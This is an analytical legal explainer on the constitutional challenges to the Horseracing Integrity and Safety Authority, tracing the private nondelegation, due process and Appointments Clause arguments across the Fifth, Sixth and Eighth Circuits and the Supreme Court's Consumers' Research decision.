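# The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority litigation and the limits of private self-regulation

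## The Horseracing Authority and the constitutional test for private power

The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020 (HISA, or the Act) places United States thoroughbred racing under one national set of rules on doping, medication and racetrack safety. Congress assigned the writing and enforcement of those rules to a private nonprofit corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority (the Authority), overseen by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which is better known for consumer protection and antitrust work. Associations of racehorse owners and trainers, racetrack companies and several states have been suing since 2021, arguing that the Constitution does not let Congress give government power to a private company in this way. The appeals courts now agree that the Authority may write rules under the amended Act, but they disagree on whether it may enforce them.

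Before the Act, each state regulated its own racing through an appointed commission. The Kentucky Horse Racing Commission, for instance, oversaw every race in Kentucky, including the Kentucky Derby. FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026), a law firm's guide to the litigation, describes years of calls for a common standard, and The Washington Times (2024) points to doping scandals and racehorse deaths as the immediate background. The bill passed with bipartisan support. The Authority's rules override state law on the same subjects, though states keep their general criminal and animal cruelty laws.

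### Who does what under the Act

The Authority incorporated in Delaware shortly before the Act passed. The Act does not require Congress to fund it. Its money comes from loans, the fines it imposes and industry fees. If a state racing commission chooses not to collect the fees, the Authority bills the industry directly. Owners, trainers, breeders, jockeys, racetracks, veterinarians and the people who work for them must register with the Authority before taking part in races under the Act. By registering, they agree to follow its rules and cooperate with its investigations. The safety program began on July 1, 2022, and the anti-doping program on May 22, 2023.

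The Authority drafts the rules, including lists of permitted and prohibited substances, standards for laboratories and racing surfaces, a schedule of penalties and the procedure for disciplinary hearings. The FTC publishes each draft in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and takes public comment. No rule takes effect until the FTC approves it, and the FTC has 60 days from publication to decide. The Act, reprinted in the *Appendix to Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, requires the FTC to approve any rule that it finds consistent with the Act and with rules it has already approved, a check lawyers call consistency review. If the FTC refuses a rule, it has 30 days to recommend changes, and the Authority may then resubmit. Since an amendment in December 2022, the FTC can also change the Authority's rules on its own initiative.

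The FTC becomes involved in enforcement much later. The Authority itself can investigate, issue subpoenas (orders to testify or hand over records), and impose civil sanctions. It can also sue in federal court to collect on a sanction, or to stop someone who is breaking the rules or is about to.

The Authority must give the day-to-day work in doping and medication cases to a contractor, which some published summaries misidentify. Congress told the Authority to seek an agreement with the U.S. Anti-Doping Agency, a private nonprofit, and to find an equally qualified body if the two could not agree. They did not reach an agreement. Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan (2026), writing for the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, recounts that the Authority turned to Drug Free Sport International, which operates as the Horseracing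 Integrity and Welfare Unit (HIWU). FBT Gibbons wrongly says that the U.S. Anti-Doping Agency created HIWU. The Fifth Circuit made a similar mistake in 2024, when it described that agency as the enforcer, and corrected it in 2026.

HIWU collects blood and urine samples at races and on unannounced visits, and it investigates, charges and penalizes violations. Liability is strict, so a trainer is liable for what a sample contains even without proof that she knew about it. According to FBT Gibbons, the person charged can accept the charge or contest it before an arbitrator whom the Authority and HIWU jointly appoint. HIWU's final decision is legally the Authority's decision.

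The Act brings in a federal official only at that point. An administrative law judge, a hearing officer within the executive branch, can review the sanction de novo, meaning without deference to HIWU. The FTC may then review the judge's decision, also de novo, on its own motion or at the sanctioned person's request. The last step is an appeal to a federal court. A fine or suspension stays in force throughout this process unless the judge or the FTC pauses it. HIWU has no part in racetrack safety, where the Authority may contract with state racing commissions for enforcement.

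Congress modeled the arrangement on the securities industry, where the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates brokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organization, a private body that makes and enforces rules for its own industry under a statute. The Authority's lawyers rely on past rulings in FINRA's favor.

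### Two coal cases and an unsettled footing

The challengers rely on the private nondelegation doctrine, the constitutional rule that a private body may exercise government power only if it is subordinate to a government agency. A subordinate body aids the agency, which supervises it and makes the final decision. Most of the doctrine comes from two old coal cases, which Justice Elena Kagan compared in the Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025).

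In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Court struck down a statute that let certain coal producers set maximum hours and minimum wages for the rest of the industry. The Court called this "delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it gave power to private persons whose interests often conflicted with those of the competitors they would bind.

Congress then passed a replacement statute that let boards of coal companies propose minimum prices, which a government agency would approve, disapprove or modify. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), the Court found this arrangement "unquestionably valid" because the boards functioned "subordinately" to an agency that had "authority and surveillance" over them. The Fifth Circuit took the test in its horseracing opinions from those phrases.

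Coal companies had a stake in both the wages they set in 1936 and the prices they proposed in 1940, but in 1940 an agency made the decision. The two cases suggest that self-interest alone does not make a scheme unconstitutional, provided that the government keeps control of the result. Courts still worry about self-interest, but they now tend to treat it separately, as a question of due process.

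That split points to a larger uncertainty about which part of the Constitution the doctrine rests on. It may rest on Articles I and II, which vest legislative powers in Congress and the executive power in the President. In a 2015 concurring opinion about the passenger railroad Amtrak, Justice Samuel Alito reasoned that private entities hold neither. Duncan cites that passage for the view that the doctrine covers enforcement as much as rulemaking. Or the doctrine may rest on the Due Process Clause of the Fifth Amendment. When the National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association and its allies (the Horsemen) first challenged the Authority's enforcement powers, the trial court in Texas rejected the claim largely because it thought those powers satisfied due process.

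When the Supreme Court addressed private delegation in 2025, it did not say which clause of the Constitution limits such delegation. The choice of clause could matter a good deal in practice. A doctrine based on Article II bears directly on who may investigate, fine and sue, while under a due process rule a court asks whether the regulator is biased and the procedure fair.

### What the Supreme Court approved in 2025

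*Consumers' Research* concerned telephone subsidies. In 1996 Congress required telecommunications carriers to pay into what is now the Universal Service Fund, which helps to pay for communications services for low-income households, people in rural and other high-cost areas, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Each quarter the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets a percentage called the contribution factor, which is the fund's projected expenses for the quarter divided by the total projected revenue of the contributing carriers. Each carrier owes that percentage of its own projected revenue. At 25 percent, a carrier that expects revenue of $100 million owes $25 million. Carriers may pass the cost on to their customers.

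In 1998 the FCC appointed the Universal Service Administrative Company (the Administrator), a private nonprofit that belongs to an association of carriers, to manage the fund. The Administrator bills the carriers, distributes the subsidies and supplies the figures the FCC uses to set the contribution factor. It adds up carriers' revenue forecasts and estimates what the subsidy programs will cost. It must send the FCC the cost estimate at least 60 days before the quarter begins and the revenue total at least 30 days before. The FCC reviews both figures, revises them if necessary, and sets and publishes the factor. It then has 14 days to reconsider, after which its regulations treat the factor as "deemed approved."

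The nonprofit Consumers' Research asked the FCC to set the factor for the first quarter of 2022 at zero instead of the proposed 25.2 percent, arguing that the whole scheme was unconstitutional. The FCC did nothing, the 25.2 percent factor took effect, and the challengers went to court. The full Fifth Circuit sided with them in 2024, holding that the combination of Congress's delegation to the FCC and the FCC's delegation to the Administrator was unconstitutional. It did not decide whether either delegation was unconstitutional on its own.

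The Supreme Court reversed 6–3 on June 27, 2025. Most of Kagan's opinion deals with the public nondelegation doctrine, which bars Congress from giving an agency power without adequate guidance on how to use it. The Court found the guidance sufficient. On the combination, Kagan wrote that the public doctrine stops agencies from legislating and the private doctrine stops private entities from governing, so two claims that fail separately also fail when combined.

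The Court rejected the private nondelegation claim, holding that the Administrator was "broadly subordinate" to the FCC. The FCC appoints the Administrator's board of directors and approves its budget. The Administrator may not make policy and must ask the FCC for guidance if a rule is unclear. It must follow the FCC's rules, orders and written directives. Anyone aggrieved by its actions can seek de novo review from the FCC.

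Kagan put the most weight on the fact that the Administrator's projections have no legal or practical effect until the FCC adopts them. Consumers' Research responded that the words "deemed approved" let the private figures become law by default. The Court replied that the FCC has already vetted the projections, turned them into a factor and published it before the 14 days begin, so the deadline only ends a last opportunity to revise.

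Consumers' Research also complained that the FCC approves the figures almost automatically. The Court considered the approval rate irrelevant, as it had been in the 1940 coal case, because the recommendations cannot take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". A low rate of revision is also hard to interpret. Former FCC commissioners told the Court that the Administrator shares its projections informally before submitting them, so the two may settle disagreements privately. Or they may have little to disagree about, because the FCC's rules closely define the Administrator's job.

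An inattentive agency can easily pass this test, so long as nothing happens without its approval. But the Court was applying the test to a private body's advice. Near the end of the opinion, Kagan describes the permissible arrangement as one in which the private entity exercises "no government power", which is in tension with the usual formula that a private body may wield such power if it is subordinate. The Court did not have to decide whether a private body may search a barn or impose a fine if an agency can review the matter afterwards. It also did not say which of the Administrator's features a scheme could do without. Both open questions matter for horseracing because the FTC neither appoints the Authority's board nor approves its budget.

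### Facial challenges and the record so far

All the appeals court rulings on private delegation under the Act concern facial challenges. In a facial challenge, the challenger claims that a law is invalid in all its applications and must show that no set of circumstances exists in which it would be valid. In an as-applied challenge, the challenger claims that a law is invalid as used against a particular person. A trainer who says that HIWU's investigators searched her barn without good reason has an as-applied complaint. The Horsemen object that Congress gave private parties the power to search at all, and their objection would remain however carefully the investigators used that power.

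Courts generally prefer as-applied challenges, and a law that survives a facial challenge can still fail in an individual case. FBT Gibbons reports that doping and medication cases are producing a growing number of as-applied suits, in which horsemen invoke due process, the right to a jury and the protection against unreasonable searches.

The facial challenges reached three regional federal appeals courts, known as circuits. The Horsemen and Texas sued in the Fifth Circuit, whose successive rulings are called *Horsemen's I*, *II* and *III*. Oklahoma, West Virginia and Louisiana led the Sixth Circuit case, which has produced *Oklahoma I* and *II*. Horsemen from Arkansas and Iowa brought the third case, *Walmsley v. Federal Trade Commission*, in the Eighth Circuit.

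The Supreme Court has acted in the litigation several times without deciding the merits. In June 2024 it declined to hear an appeal from *Oklahoma I*. Hegarty (2024) reported this under the headline *Supreme Court rejects appeal, upholds HISA's constitutionality*, which is an overstatement because declining to hear a case is not a ruling on its merits. In October 2024 the Court stayed *Horsemen's II*, which, as Jenner & Block's *Racing on the Emergency Docket* explains, kept the Act in effect while the justices considered whether to take the case. Three days after *Consumers' Research*, the Court vacated (cancelled) the judgments in all three cases and sent them back for new decisions. *Anti-HISA Lawsuit By Three States Asks For Yet Another Go* (Thornton, 2026) sets out that sequence.

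The Eighth Circuit had not ruled again by July 2026. The Fifth Circuit has put its latest ruling on hold, so the Act stays in force there for now, except in Louisiana, where separate litigation blocks it. The three states petitioned the Supreme Court again on May 15, 2026 (docket, *Oklahoma v. United States*, 2026), and the federal government filed its response in August (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026, *Brief for the Federal Respondents*).

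| Date | Court | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| November 18, 2022 | Fifth Circuit, *Horsemen's I* | Rulemaking scheme invalid; enforcement not decided |
| March 3, 2023 | Sixth Circuit, *Oklahoma I* | Amended Act valid, both rulemaking and enforcement |
| May 4, 2023 | Federal trial court in Texas | All of the Horsemen's and their allies' claims rejected |
| June 24, 2024 | Supreme Court | Review of *Oklahoma I* declined |
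| July 5, 2024 | Fifth Circuit, *Horsemen's II* | Rulemaking valid; enforcement invalid |
| 2024, after *Horsemen's II* | Eighth Circuit, *Walmsley* | Rulemaking and enforcement valid |
| October 28, 2024 | Supreme Court | *Horsemen's II* stayed |
| June 30, 2025 | Supreme Court | All three appeals court judgments vacated and remanded |
| December 17, 2025 | Sixth Circuit, *Oklahoma II* | Rulemaking and enforcement valid |
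| June 11, 2026 | Fifth Circuit, *Horsemen's III* | Rulemaking valid; enforcement invalid |

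## The power to write rules, and who sits on the board

In *Horsemen's I*, decided in November 2022, the Fifth Circuit applied the subordination test from the coal cases to the Act as Congress first passed it. The FTC had to approve every proposed rule that passed consistency review, and the FTC conceded that this review did not cover the Authority's policy choices. If two proposed rules took opposite sides of a disputed question but were both consistent with the Act, the FTC would have had to approve whichever one the Authority submitted.

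The FTC had two other powers, but the Fifth Circuit found neither sufficient. If the FTC refused a draft, it could recommend changes but could not make them. It could also issue an interim rule, but only if it had good cause to skip the usual public comment and the rule was necessary to protect horses or the integrity of the sport. The court described this as rulemaking on a "break-glass-in-case-of-an-emergency basis", a phrase the Sixth Circuit (2023) later quoted in *Oklahoma I*. On ordinary questions the Authority decided and the FTC had to accept its decision, so the court concluded that the Authority was not subordinate. Because this was true of every rule the Authority might propose, the facial challenge succeeded.

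### The horseshoe rule, before and after

The Authority's racetrack safety rules restrict the horseshoes that horses may wear in races. The FTC's *Order Approving the Racetrack Safety Rule* (2022) brought those rules into force. Duncan recounts that when some commenters objected to the horseshoe restrictions, the FTC told them it lacked the power to question the Authority's view. The National HBPA, the horsemen's association that brought the Texas case, complained that the FTC had rubber-stamped the whole package even though it found many of the industry's comments useful. The court found the FTC's answer to the commenters more damaging than its approval of the whole package, because the FTC would have had to approve the horseshoe rule even if it had disliked it.

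Congress amended the Act the following month to remove the interim-rule power and let the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules through ordinary notice-and-comment rulemaking. The wording comes from the Maloney Act, the 1938 securities statute behind FINRA, which lets the SEC "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the rules of a self-regulatory organization. The original Act had no such provision, and *Horsemen's I* had called this the "key distinction" between the two schemes.

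If the Authority proposed the same horseshoe rule today, it would still write the draft, and the FTC would still have to approve a draft that was consistent with the Act and with rules already approved. But the FTC could no longer tell objectors that it had no power over the matter. It could propose its own horseshoe standard, take comments and replace the Authority's version. Like any agency, it would have to explain the change. In court, it would have to show that it had good reasons and believed the new policy was better, but not that the policy was in fact better. The FTC would then also check later drafts against its own standard, so a draft restoring the Authority's old horseshoe rule would fail consistency review.

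The FTC quickly accepted this reading. In January 2023 it ratified its earlier orders on the Authority's rules, explaining that the new power allowed it to "exercise its own policy choices". Its routine review seems to have changed less. When the FTC approved a set of racetrack safety changes that it had published in April 2024, it still described the test as consistency with the Act and with its own procedural rules for submissions. The amendment kept that test and added a separate, discretionary power to overrule the Authority.

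### Why the courts accepted the repair

The Sixth Circuit was the first appeals court to rule on the amended Act, in March 2023. Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton reasoned in *Oklahoma I* that the power to rewrite any rule made the FTC "the primary rule-maker" and the Authority its subordinate. He added that because the FTC can change a bad rule, the public can fairly hold it accountable for leaving one in place. The Fifth Circuit agreed in *Horsemen's II*, and the Eighth Circuit followed in *Walmsley* in September 2024. The Sixth and Fifth Circuits ruled the same way again after the Supreme Court's remand.

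The amended scheme closely resembles the coal-price scheme that the Supreme Court upheld in 1940. It also helped that the parties in the Sixth Circuit agreed that the FTC may modify the Authority's rules as it wishes and accepted subordination as the test. In *Oklahoma II*, Sutton noted that whether subordination always saves a private delegation "raises complex separation-of-powers questions", which he left for another case.

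The Horsemen still objected that the Authority writes the rules and that the FTC must approve them if they clear the low bar of consistency review. Duncan replied that the problem in 2022 was the agency's inability to second-guess the Authority's drafts, not private drafting itself. He also thought that consistency review now has "new bite" because the FTC controls the rules with which a draft must be consistent. That is true only where the FTC has written or revised a rule. On other subjects, consistency review may be nearly as narrow as it was before the amendment, and the FTC's real control lies in its power to change the rule later.

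That makes the objection about timing more serious. The FTC can modify rules that the Authority has "promulgated", and ordinary rulemaking is slow, so a trainer might have to obey a rule for months while the FTC works on replacing it. The courts suggested several ways around this:

- The FTC could adopt a standing rule that delays every new Authority rule, for example by 180 days, as the Sixth Circuit proposed in *Oklahoma I*.
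- The FTC could hold back a draft until its own version is ready. The 60-day limit for a decision runs from publication, and *Oklahoma II* points out that the Act sets no deadline for publishing.
- The FTC could use emergency rulemaking to postpone a particular rule, which is Duncan's suggestion.

The FTC could do each of these things, but the Act does not require any of them. Having the power to do them is enough to answer a facial challenge. It would be a weaker answer to a trainer whom the Authority had punished under a rule that the FTC was trying to replace. Both courts left room for that trainer to bring an as-applied challenge.

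Texas argued that the FTC's new power is too limited because the amendment names particular purposes, such as ensuring "the fair administration of the Authority". But the same sentence ends with a catchall that allows changes "otherwise in furtherance of the purposes" of the Act. Duncan noted that in 1987 the Supreme Court read matching language in the securities statute broadly, to let the SEC require any rules it thinks necessary. This also answered the Horsemen's complaint that the FTC has less control over the Authority than the SEC has over FINRA. The SEC has enforcement tools that the FTC lacks, but both agencies now have the same general power over rules.

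The challengers also pointed to ways the Authority might escape FTC control without writing a rule. The Horsemen worried about guidance documents, which state how the Authority interprets its rules. Duncan answered that guidance does not have the force of law and that the FTC can override it by rule. The FTC could do so only after the guidance was in effect, because under the Act guidance takes effect on the day the Authority submits it to the FTC. Oklahoma pointed to the Authority's power to bring other breeds under the Act when a state racing commission or breed organization asks. In *Oklahoma II*, Sutton replied that the FTC could revoke such a decision or attach conditions to it.

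After *Consumers' Research*, Texas objected that the FTC, unlike the FCC, neither appoints the private body's board nor approves its budget. Duncan accepted the difference but thought it mattered less than the FTC's final say over the content of any rule "before it ever takes effect". When the FTC disagrees with a rule on policy grounds, it has that say only if it can delay the rule while it prepares changes, so Duncan's response to Texas depends on the FTC's power to delay.

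Texas's point about the budget is more accurate about the Act than about practice, since the FTC approved the Authority's 2025 budget under its own oversight rule. The FTC also has some indirect influence over appointments, because the Authority must submit its bylaws for approval, and the bylaws cover how the board fills vacancies.

TrueNicks' *CDI Prevails Over HISA in Fee Assessment Litigation* reports that on April 1, 2026, Judge Benjamin Beaton of the federal trial court in Louisville sided with the racetrack company Churchill Downs, ruling that the Authority had unlawfully based tracks' fees partly on purses, the prize money for races. Daily Racing Form's *Churchill Downs Inc gets symbolic victory HISA suit* explains that the victory was largely symbolic because a formula based only on the number of racing starts had already taken effect at the beginning of 2026.

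### Are the directors regulating their competitors?

The Authority's board has nine directors. Five, including the chair, must come from outside the horse industry, and four represent groups within it, such as owners, trainers, jockeys and racetracks, with no more than one from each group. A nominating committee of seven people from business, sports and academia chose the first directors and recommends replacements. The Authority's own corporate documents named the original committee, the board fills vacancies on it, and no federal official chooses members of either body.

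The Horsemen argued that this arrangement violates due process because it lets people with a financial stake in racing regulate their competitors. They relied on the wording of *Carter Coal*, in which the Court wrote that the private regulators' interests "may be and often are adverse" to those of others in the same business. They read "may be" to mean that they did not have to prove an actual conflict.

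The Act's conflict-of-interest rules defeated the facial version of this claim. They bar from the board anyone who has a financial interest in horses covered by the Act or supplies goods or services to them. They also bar officers of industry organizations, and the employees, business associates and immediate family of anyone in these groups. The rules apply even to the four industry seats, so someone who currently owns racehorses cannot sit as the owners' representative.

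The Horsemen pointed out that the rules cover interests in horses but not in racetracks, and Duncan's opinion does not address that point separately. The rules also do not apply to the industry members of the committees that advise the board on doping and track safety. Those members are a minority on each committee, but an industry director chairs the safety committee, which develops the recommendations for safety rules. A committee member with a stake in the outcome could therefore influence a draft, though the board and the FTC would both have to approve it before it became a rule.

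The Horsemen also argued that particular directors and committee members had conflicts of interest, but they lost on the evidence. At a one-day trial in Texas, they relied only on biographical information about the members' careers and past interests. The trial judge thought this might show, at most, that some members did not qualify as independent, but not that they stood to gain from the rules they were making. The Fifth Circuit found no error in that conclusion. Better evidence could produce a different result in another case.

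A federal trial judge in Kentucky had rejected a similar claim in 2022 for a different reason. He reasoned that even if the directors were self-interested competitors, they were subordinate to the FTC and so were not really regulating anyone. He wrote before the amendment, when the FTC had much weaker control over the rules, and five months later *Horsemen's I* rejected his view of that control. The Fifth Circuit's reasoning on due process is stronger because it does not depend on how the delegation claim is decided.

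### Private company or part of the government?

Gulf Coast Racing, a Texas racetrack company, argued instead that the Authority is part of the federal government, whatever Congress called it. If so, the Appointments Clause of Article II would govern how its directors are chosen. The President must appoint principal officers with the Senate's consent, but Congress may let the President alone, the courts or the heads of departments appoint inferior officers. The Authority's directors were not appointed in any of these ways.

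The Horsemen called this theory "fundamentally incompatible" with their own, which assumes that the Authority is private. Duncan agreed that the two claims appear mutually exclusive. To decide between them, he applied the test from *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), in which the Supreme Court held that the passenger railroad Amtrak had to respect the First Amendment even though its statute called it a private company. The Court treated Amtrak as part of the government because the government had created it by special law to further governmental objectives and had kept permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors.

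The Fifth Circuit found none of Amtrak's governmental features in the Authority. The Authority incorporated under Delaware law before the Act passed, and the government has no role in appointing its board. Those differences are clear, but the court's finding that the Authority does not pursue governmental objectives is harder to accept. Judge Duncan described it as a private association formed to deal with doping, medication and safety in racing, but Congress pursued the same objectives in the Act, and the Authority's rules override state law.

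Gulf Coast warned that under this test Congress could give all executive power to an existing private company and avoid the Appointments Clause. Duncan answered that the private nondelegation doctrine would prevent this. A regulator that is exempt from the Appointments Clause because it is private must still satisfy that doctrine.

This leaves Congress with an awkward choice when it designs such a body. Government control helps to show that a private regulator is subordinate, and in *Consumers' Research* the Supreme Court counted the agency-appointed board in the scheme's favor. But under *Lebron*, a corporation is part of the government if the government creates it for its own purposes and appoints most of its board. For example, the statute for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees auditors, calls it private, but the SEC appoints its five members. In a 2010 Supreme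 Court case, the parties agreed that it was part of the government for constitutional purposes.

Congress can reduce the risk by giving an agency control over a private body's decisions while leaving the choice of directors to others, roughly as the 2022 amendment did for rulemaking. Some risk may remain, because when the Supreme Court returned to Amtrak in 2015, it considered "the practical reality of federal control and supervision" as well as who appointed the board. Congress could instead create an openly governmental regulator with directors appointed as Article II requires, but it would then give up the private, self-governing board it wanted for horseracing.

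## The power to enforce the rules, and why the appeals courts disagree

The 2022 amendment gave the FTC final say over the content of the rules but did not change the Act's enforcement sections, which still let the Authority investigate, search, charge and fine people without asking the FTC first. The Fifth Circuit has held twice, in *Horsemen's II* and *Horsemen's III*, that this makes the enforcement provisions invalid on their face. The Sixth Circuit has upheld them twice, and a divided Eighth Circuit panel upheld them once, in *Walmsley*.

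### A doping case from search to appeal

*Horsemen's III* largely reissues the 2024 opinion, with a new section on *Consumers' Research* and several new footnotes. One footnote describes what happened to people the Authority pursued. Duncan writes that in the Lynch case, three private investigators went to a woman's home to serve her with notice of an alleged doping violation, although the Act does not require in-person notice. They questioned her in a small room, then searched the barn and her mother's car for banned substances. She received a $55,000 fine and a 48-month ban from racing. She appealed to the FTC but settled with the Authority before the appeal was decided. Duncan calls these facts uncontested, though he takes the description of a "coercive interrogation" from a filing titled "Statement of Contested Facts".

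The FTC had no part in the decisions to investigate Lynch, visit her home or search the barn. If she had refused to give investigators records they wanted, the Authority could at that time have issued a subpoena without the FTC's permission. Private parties also decided to charge and penalize her. A federal official could intervene only after the sanction, when Lynch or the FTC could ask an administrative law judge to review it. An appeal does not automatically suspend the penalty.

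In the Perez case, investigators found two buckets of a newly banned substance in a veterinarian's trailer two weeks after the ban took effect. The Authority and the judge both accepted that he had bought the substance long before the ban, had forgotten about it and had not tried to use it on a horse. He still received a $5,000 fine and a 14-month ban from practice. The judge upheld the penalty, and the FTC declined to review it. The FTC's refusal shows that a sanction can stand without the commissioners ever ruling on it. That is more relevant to private delegation than the severity of the penalty, since a federal agency could enforce a strict rule just as severely.

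By June 3, 2026, the Authority's website listed 3,307 enforcement rulings. Duncan cited only the total, which shows how often the Authority enforces its rules but not how often it searches anyone. He used it to answer the Authority's argument that the Horsemen had sued too early. Registering had also required the Horsemen to agree to searches and subpoenas, and the Authority had barred member racetracks in Texas from broadcasting races out of state because the tracks had not registered.

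### Does later review amount to control?

Duncan acknowledges that the FTC's power to review sanctions is the Authority's best argument. Chief Judge Sutton accepted it in the Sixth Circuit's *State of Oklahoma v. United States* (2025), known as *Oklahoma II*. The FTC can review a sanction afresh, pause it during the review, and reverse it. Sutton's example is a jockey who whips a horse too often in full view of a camera. Nobody needs to search a barn or issue a subpoena, and the only real question is the penalty. Sauer and colleagues, in the federal government's version of the example, add that the judge and the FTC could watch the same video, so the Authority's decision would amount to a recommendation.

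Duncan answers that enforcement includes everything that happens before the FTC reviews the penalty. If the FTC reversed a horse owner's fine, investigators would still have searched his property and the Authority would still have prosecuted him. Duncan imagines a city that lets a private group of car enthusiasts stop speeding drivers and write tickets, while the police department and the mayor review the fines. He thinks anyone would say that the group enforces the speeding laws. Settlements also support his view. Lynch's case ended in a settlement, without an FTC ruling on her sanction, yet it would be odd to say that nobody had enforced the Act against her.

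The two courts are describing different kinds of cases. Later review can almost completely correct a fine for overuse of the whip, but it cannot undo a search or give back the months of a suspension a trainer has already served. Sutton wrote that no sanction goes into "final effect" without the FTC's approval, but a sanction can do a lot of harm before then.

In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that FINRA could not summarily expel a firm from the securities industry before the SEC had reviewed the expulsion, because review after the firm had shut down would be an "academic exercise". Sutton took the decision as support for waiting, because Alpine had challenged a particular enforcement action. A racing company in the same position could do the same.

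The argument from later review does not work for injunctions, which are court orders to stop breaking the rules. The Act lets the Authority seek one against anyone who has broken a rule or is about to, and it gives the FTC no stated role before or after the suit. Duncan therefore thought this power would be unconstitutional even if later review were enough for fines. He contrasted it with the False Claims Act, under which private people can sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it. The government can take over such a case, veto a settlement or have the suit dismissed.

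Sutton did not finally decide whether the power to sue is valid, because the Authority had never used it and Oklahoma had challenged the enforcement powers as a whole. He also pointed out that at times in American history private lawyers regularly conducted criminal prosecutions. In his view, whether a private body may enforce the law depends on whether an agency supervises it.

### Can the FTC require the Authority to ask first?

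The objection to late review is much weaker if the FTC can make the Authority seek permission before it acts. The Sixth Circuit first relied on this possibility in *Oklahoma I*, and Sutton developed it in *Oklahoma II*. He reasoned that the FTC's power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules also covers the Authority's enforcement procedures. Under that reading, the FTC could require approval before every investigation, order the Authority to drop a misguided one, or make it pay for a suspect's lawyer.

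Duncan replied that some of these measures would rewrite the statute. The Act has the FTC, the Authority and the anti-doping contractor enforce it "each within the scope of their powers and responsibilities", and it gives the Authority the power to investigate and issue subpoenas. An agency cannot change that division by rule. Duncan relied on *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the student loan case, in which the Supreme Court said that permission to "modify" a scheme does not allow "basic and fundamental changes". The FTC could forbid searches without probable cause, but a private body would still conduct the searches. In his view, requiring the FTC to approve each search would change who holds the power.

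The Sixth Circuit observed that rewriting the Authority's rules is one of the FTC's powers under the Act, so the phrase about powers and responsibilities does not settle the dispute. The Act also requires the Authority to propose rules on investigations, subpoenas, access to property and disciplinary hearings, and these rules take effect only if the FTC approves them. Congress plainly expected the FTC to have some control over these subjects. It remains disputed whether that control extends to approving individual cases.

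Duncan has better evidence in the Act's separate section on deceptive horse sales, which lets the Authority only "recommend" that the FTC bring an enforcement action. Congress evidently knew how to reserve enforcement decisions for the FTC, and it did not do so for doping or track safety. Sutton reasoned that deceptive sales are the FTC's ordinary business, so the agency needed less help with them than with the details of racing. He added that the Act never calls the Authority's enforcement power exclusive, and that courts should prefer a reasonable reading that keeps a statute constitutional.

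Oklahoma also invoked a 2001 Supreme Court ruling that an agency cannot cure an unlawful delegation by choosing to limit its own power. Sutton thought that rule did not apply, because it covers cases where Congress gave an agency too little guidance, and this dispute is about whether Congress put the FTC in charge of the Authority. The FTC is not repairing the statute when it uses control that Congress gave it. This reply works only if Sutton is right that the Act gives the FTC that control.

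In *Walmsley*, the Eighth Circuit majority disagreed with the Fifth Circuit about the reach of the FTC's rulemaking power and upheld the enforcement provisions. Judge Raymond Gruender dissented in part and took the Fifth Circuit's view.

The FTC has since acted on the broader reading. In September 2025 the Authority proposed a rule requiring it to get FTC approval before issuing a subpoena or bringing a civil enforcement suit. Sutton cited the proposal as a "proof of concept", and the FTC approved the rule on December 19, 2025, two days after his decision. *Horsemen's III*, issued six months later, does not discuss the rule, but Duncan's reasoning implies that the FTC had no power to adopt it.

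The rule also covers only part of the dispute. It restricts the Authority's power to issue subpoenas and seek injunctions, but according to Sauer and colleagues, the Authority said in 2024 that it had never done either, so it had apparently not needed those powers. By their account, the rule does not require approval for searches or charges, so it would not have brought the FTC into the Lynch case any earlier.

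### Is the possibility of control enough?

Sutton reasoned that because Oklahoma brought a facial challenge, the FTC's power to bring the Authority under control was enough to defeat it, whether the FTC turns out to be strict or lenient. The whipping case, in which later review would cover everything in dispute, was also enough on its own. Sauer and colleagues make the same argument for the government, saying that even if some searches raise constitutional problems, the final decisions on sanctions would still be lawful.

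Duncan also applied the demanding standard for facial challenges, and he thought the Horsemen had met it. They objected that Congress had given the Authority the power to enforce the Act, and the Authority holds that power in every case. On this reasoning even the whipping case is a problem, since the Authority decides to bring the charge and its penalty can take effect before any official reviews it.

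Sutton accepted that some structural defects invalidate a law in all its applications. His example was an unconstitutionally appointed official, who may not use any government power. The Horsemen's claim looks much like that example if the Constitution requires government control from the start of an investigation. If control at the end is enough, the claim depends on what happened in each case, and a facial challenge is the wrong way to bring it. The choice between a facial and an as-applied challenge therefore depends partly on how much supervision the Constitution requires, which is the question the courts were trying to answer.

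The Fifth Circuit had also relied on steps the FTC might take when it upheld the rulemaking scheme. Duncan saw no inconsistency, because the FTC can delay a new rule without changing anyone's powers under the Act, but he thought that requiring approval for searches would change them. Much of the disagreement about facial challenges therefore depends on what the Act allows the FTC to do.

Under the Sixth Circuit's approach, a trainer has to bring her own case after the Authority has acted against her, and she might face two further obstacles. The agreement she signed when she registered might waive some objections to enforcement. The Authority's investigations also might not count as government action, in which case the constitutional limits on searches and compelled testimony may not apply. Sutton left both questions open because the parties had not briefed them.

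### What the SEC can do that the FTC cannot

The Authority compares its role to FINRA's, which the courts have long accepted. Duncan thought the enforcement powers written into the statutes differed in important ways between the two bodies. His comparison follows.

| Power | SEC over FINRA | FTC over the Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate and enforce the rules directly | Yes | No |
| Issue subpoenas | Yes | No, the Authority has this power |
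| Bring civil suits | Yes, and FINRA cannot | No, only the Authority can |
| Withdraw recognition | Yes | No, the Act names the Authority |
| Remove directors | Yes, for cause | No, the board removes them by a two-thirds vote |

The differences matter most when the private body does too little or handles a case badly. The SEC can take over and enforce FINRA's rules itself, and can ultimately end FINRA's role. The FTC would have to write new rules for the Authority or ask Congress to change the Act. But the table does not show which of the SEC's powers the Constitution requires, and Duncan did not say which the FTC would need.

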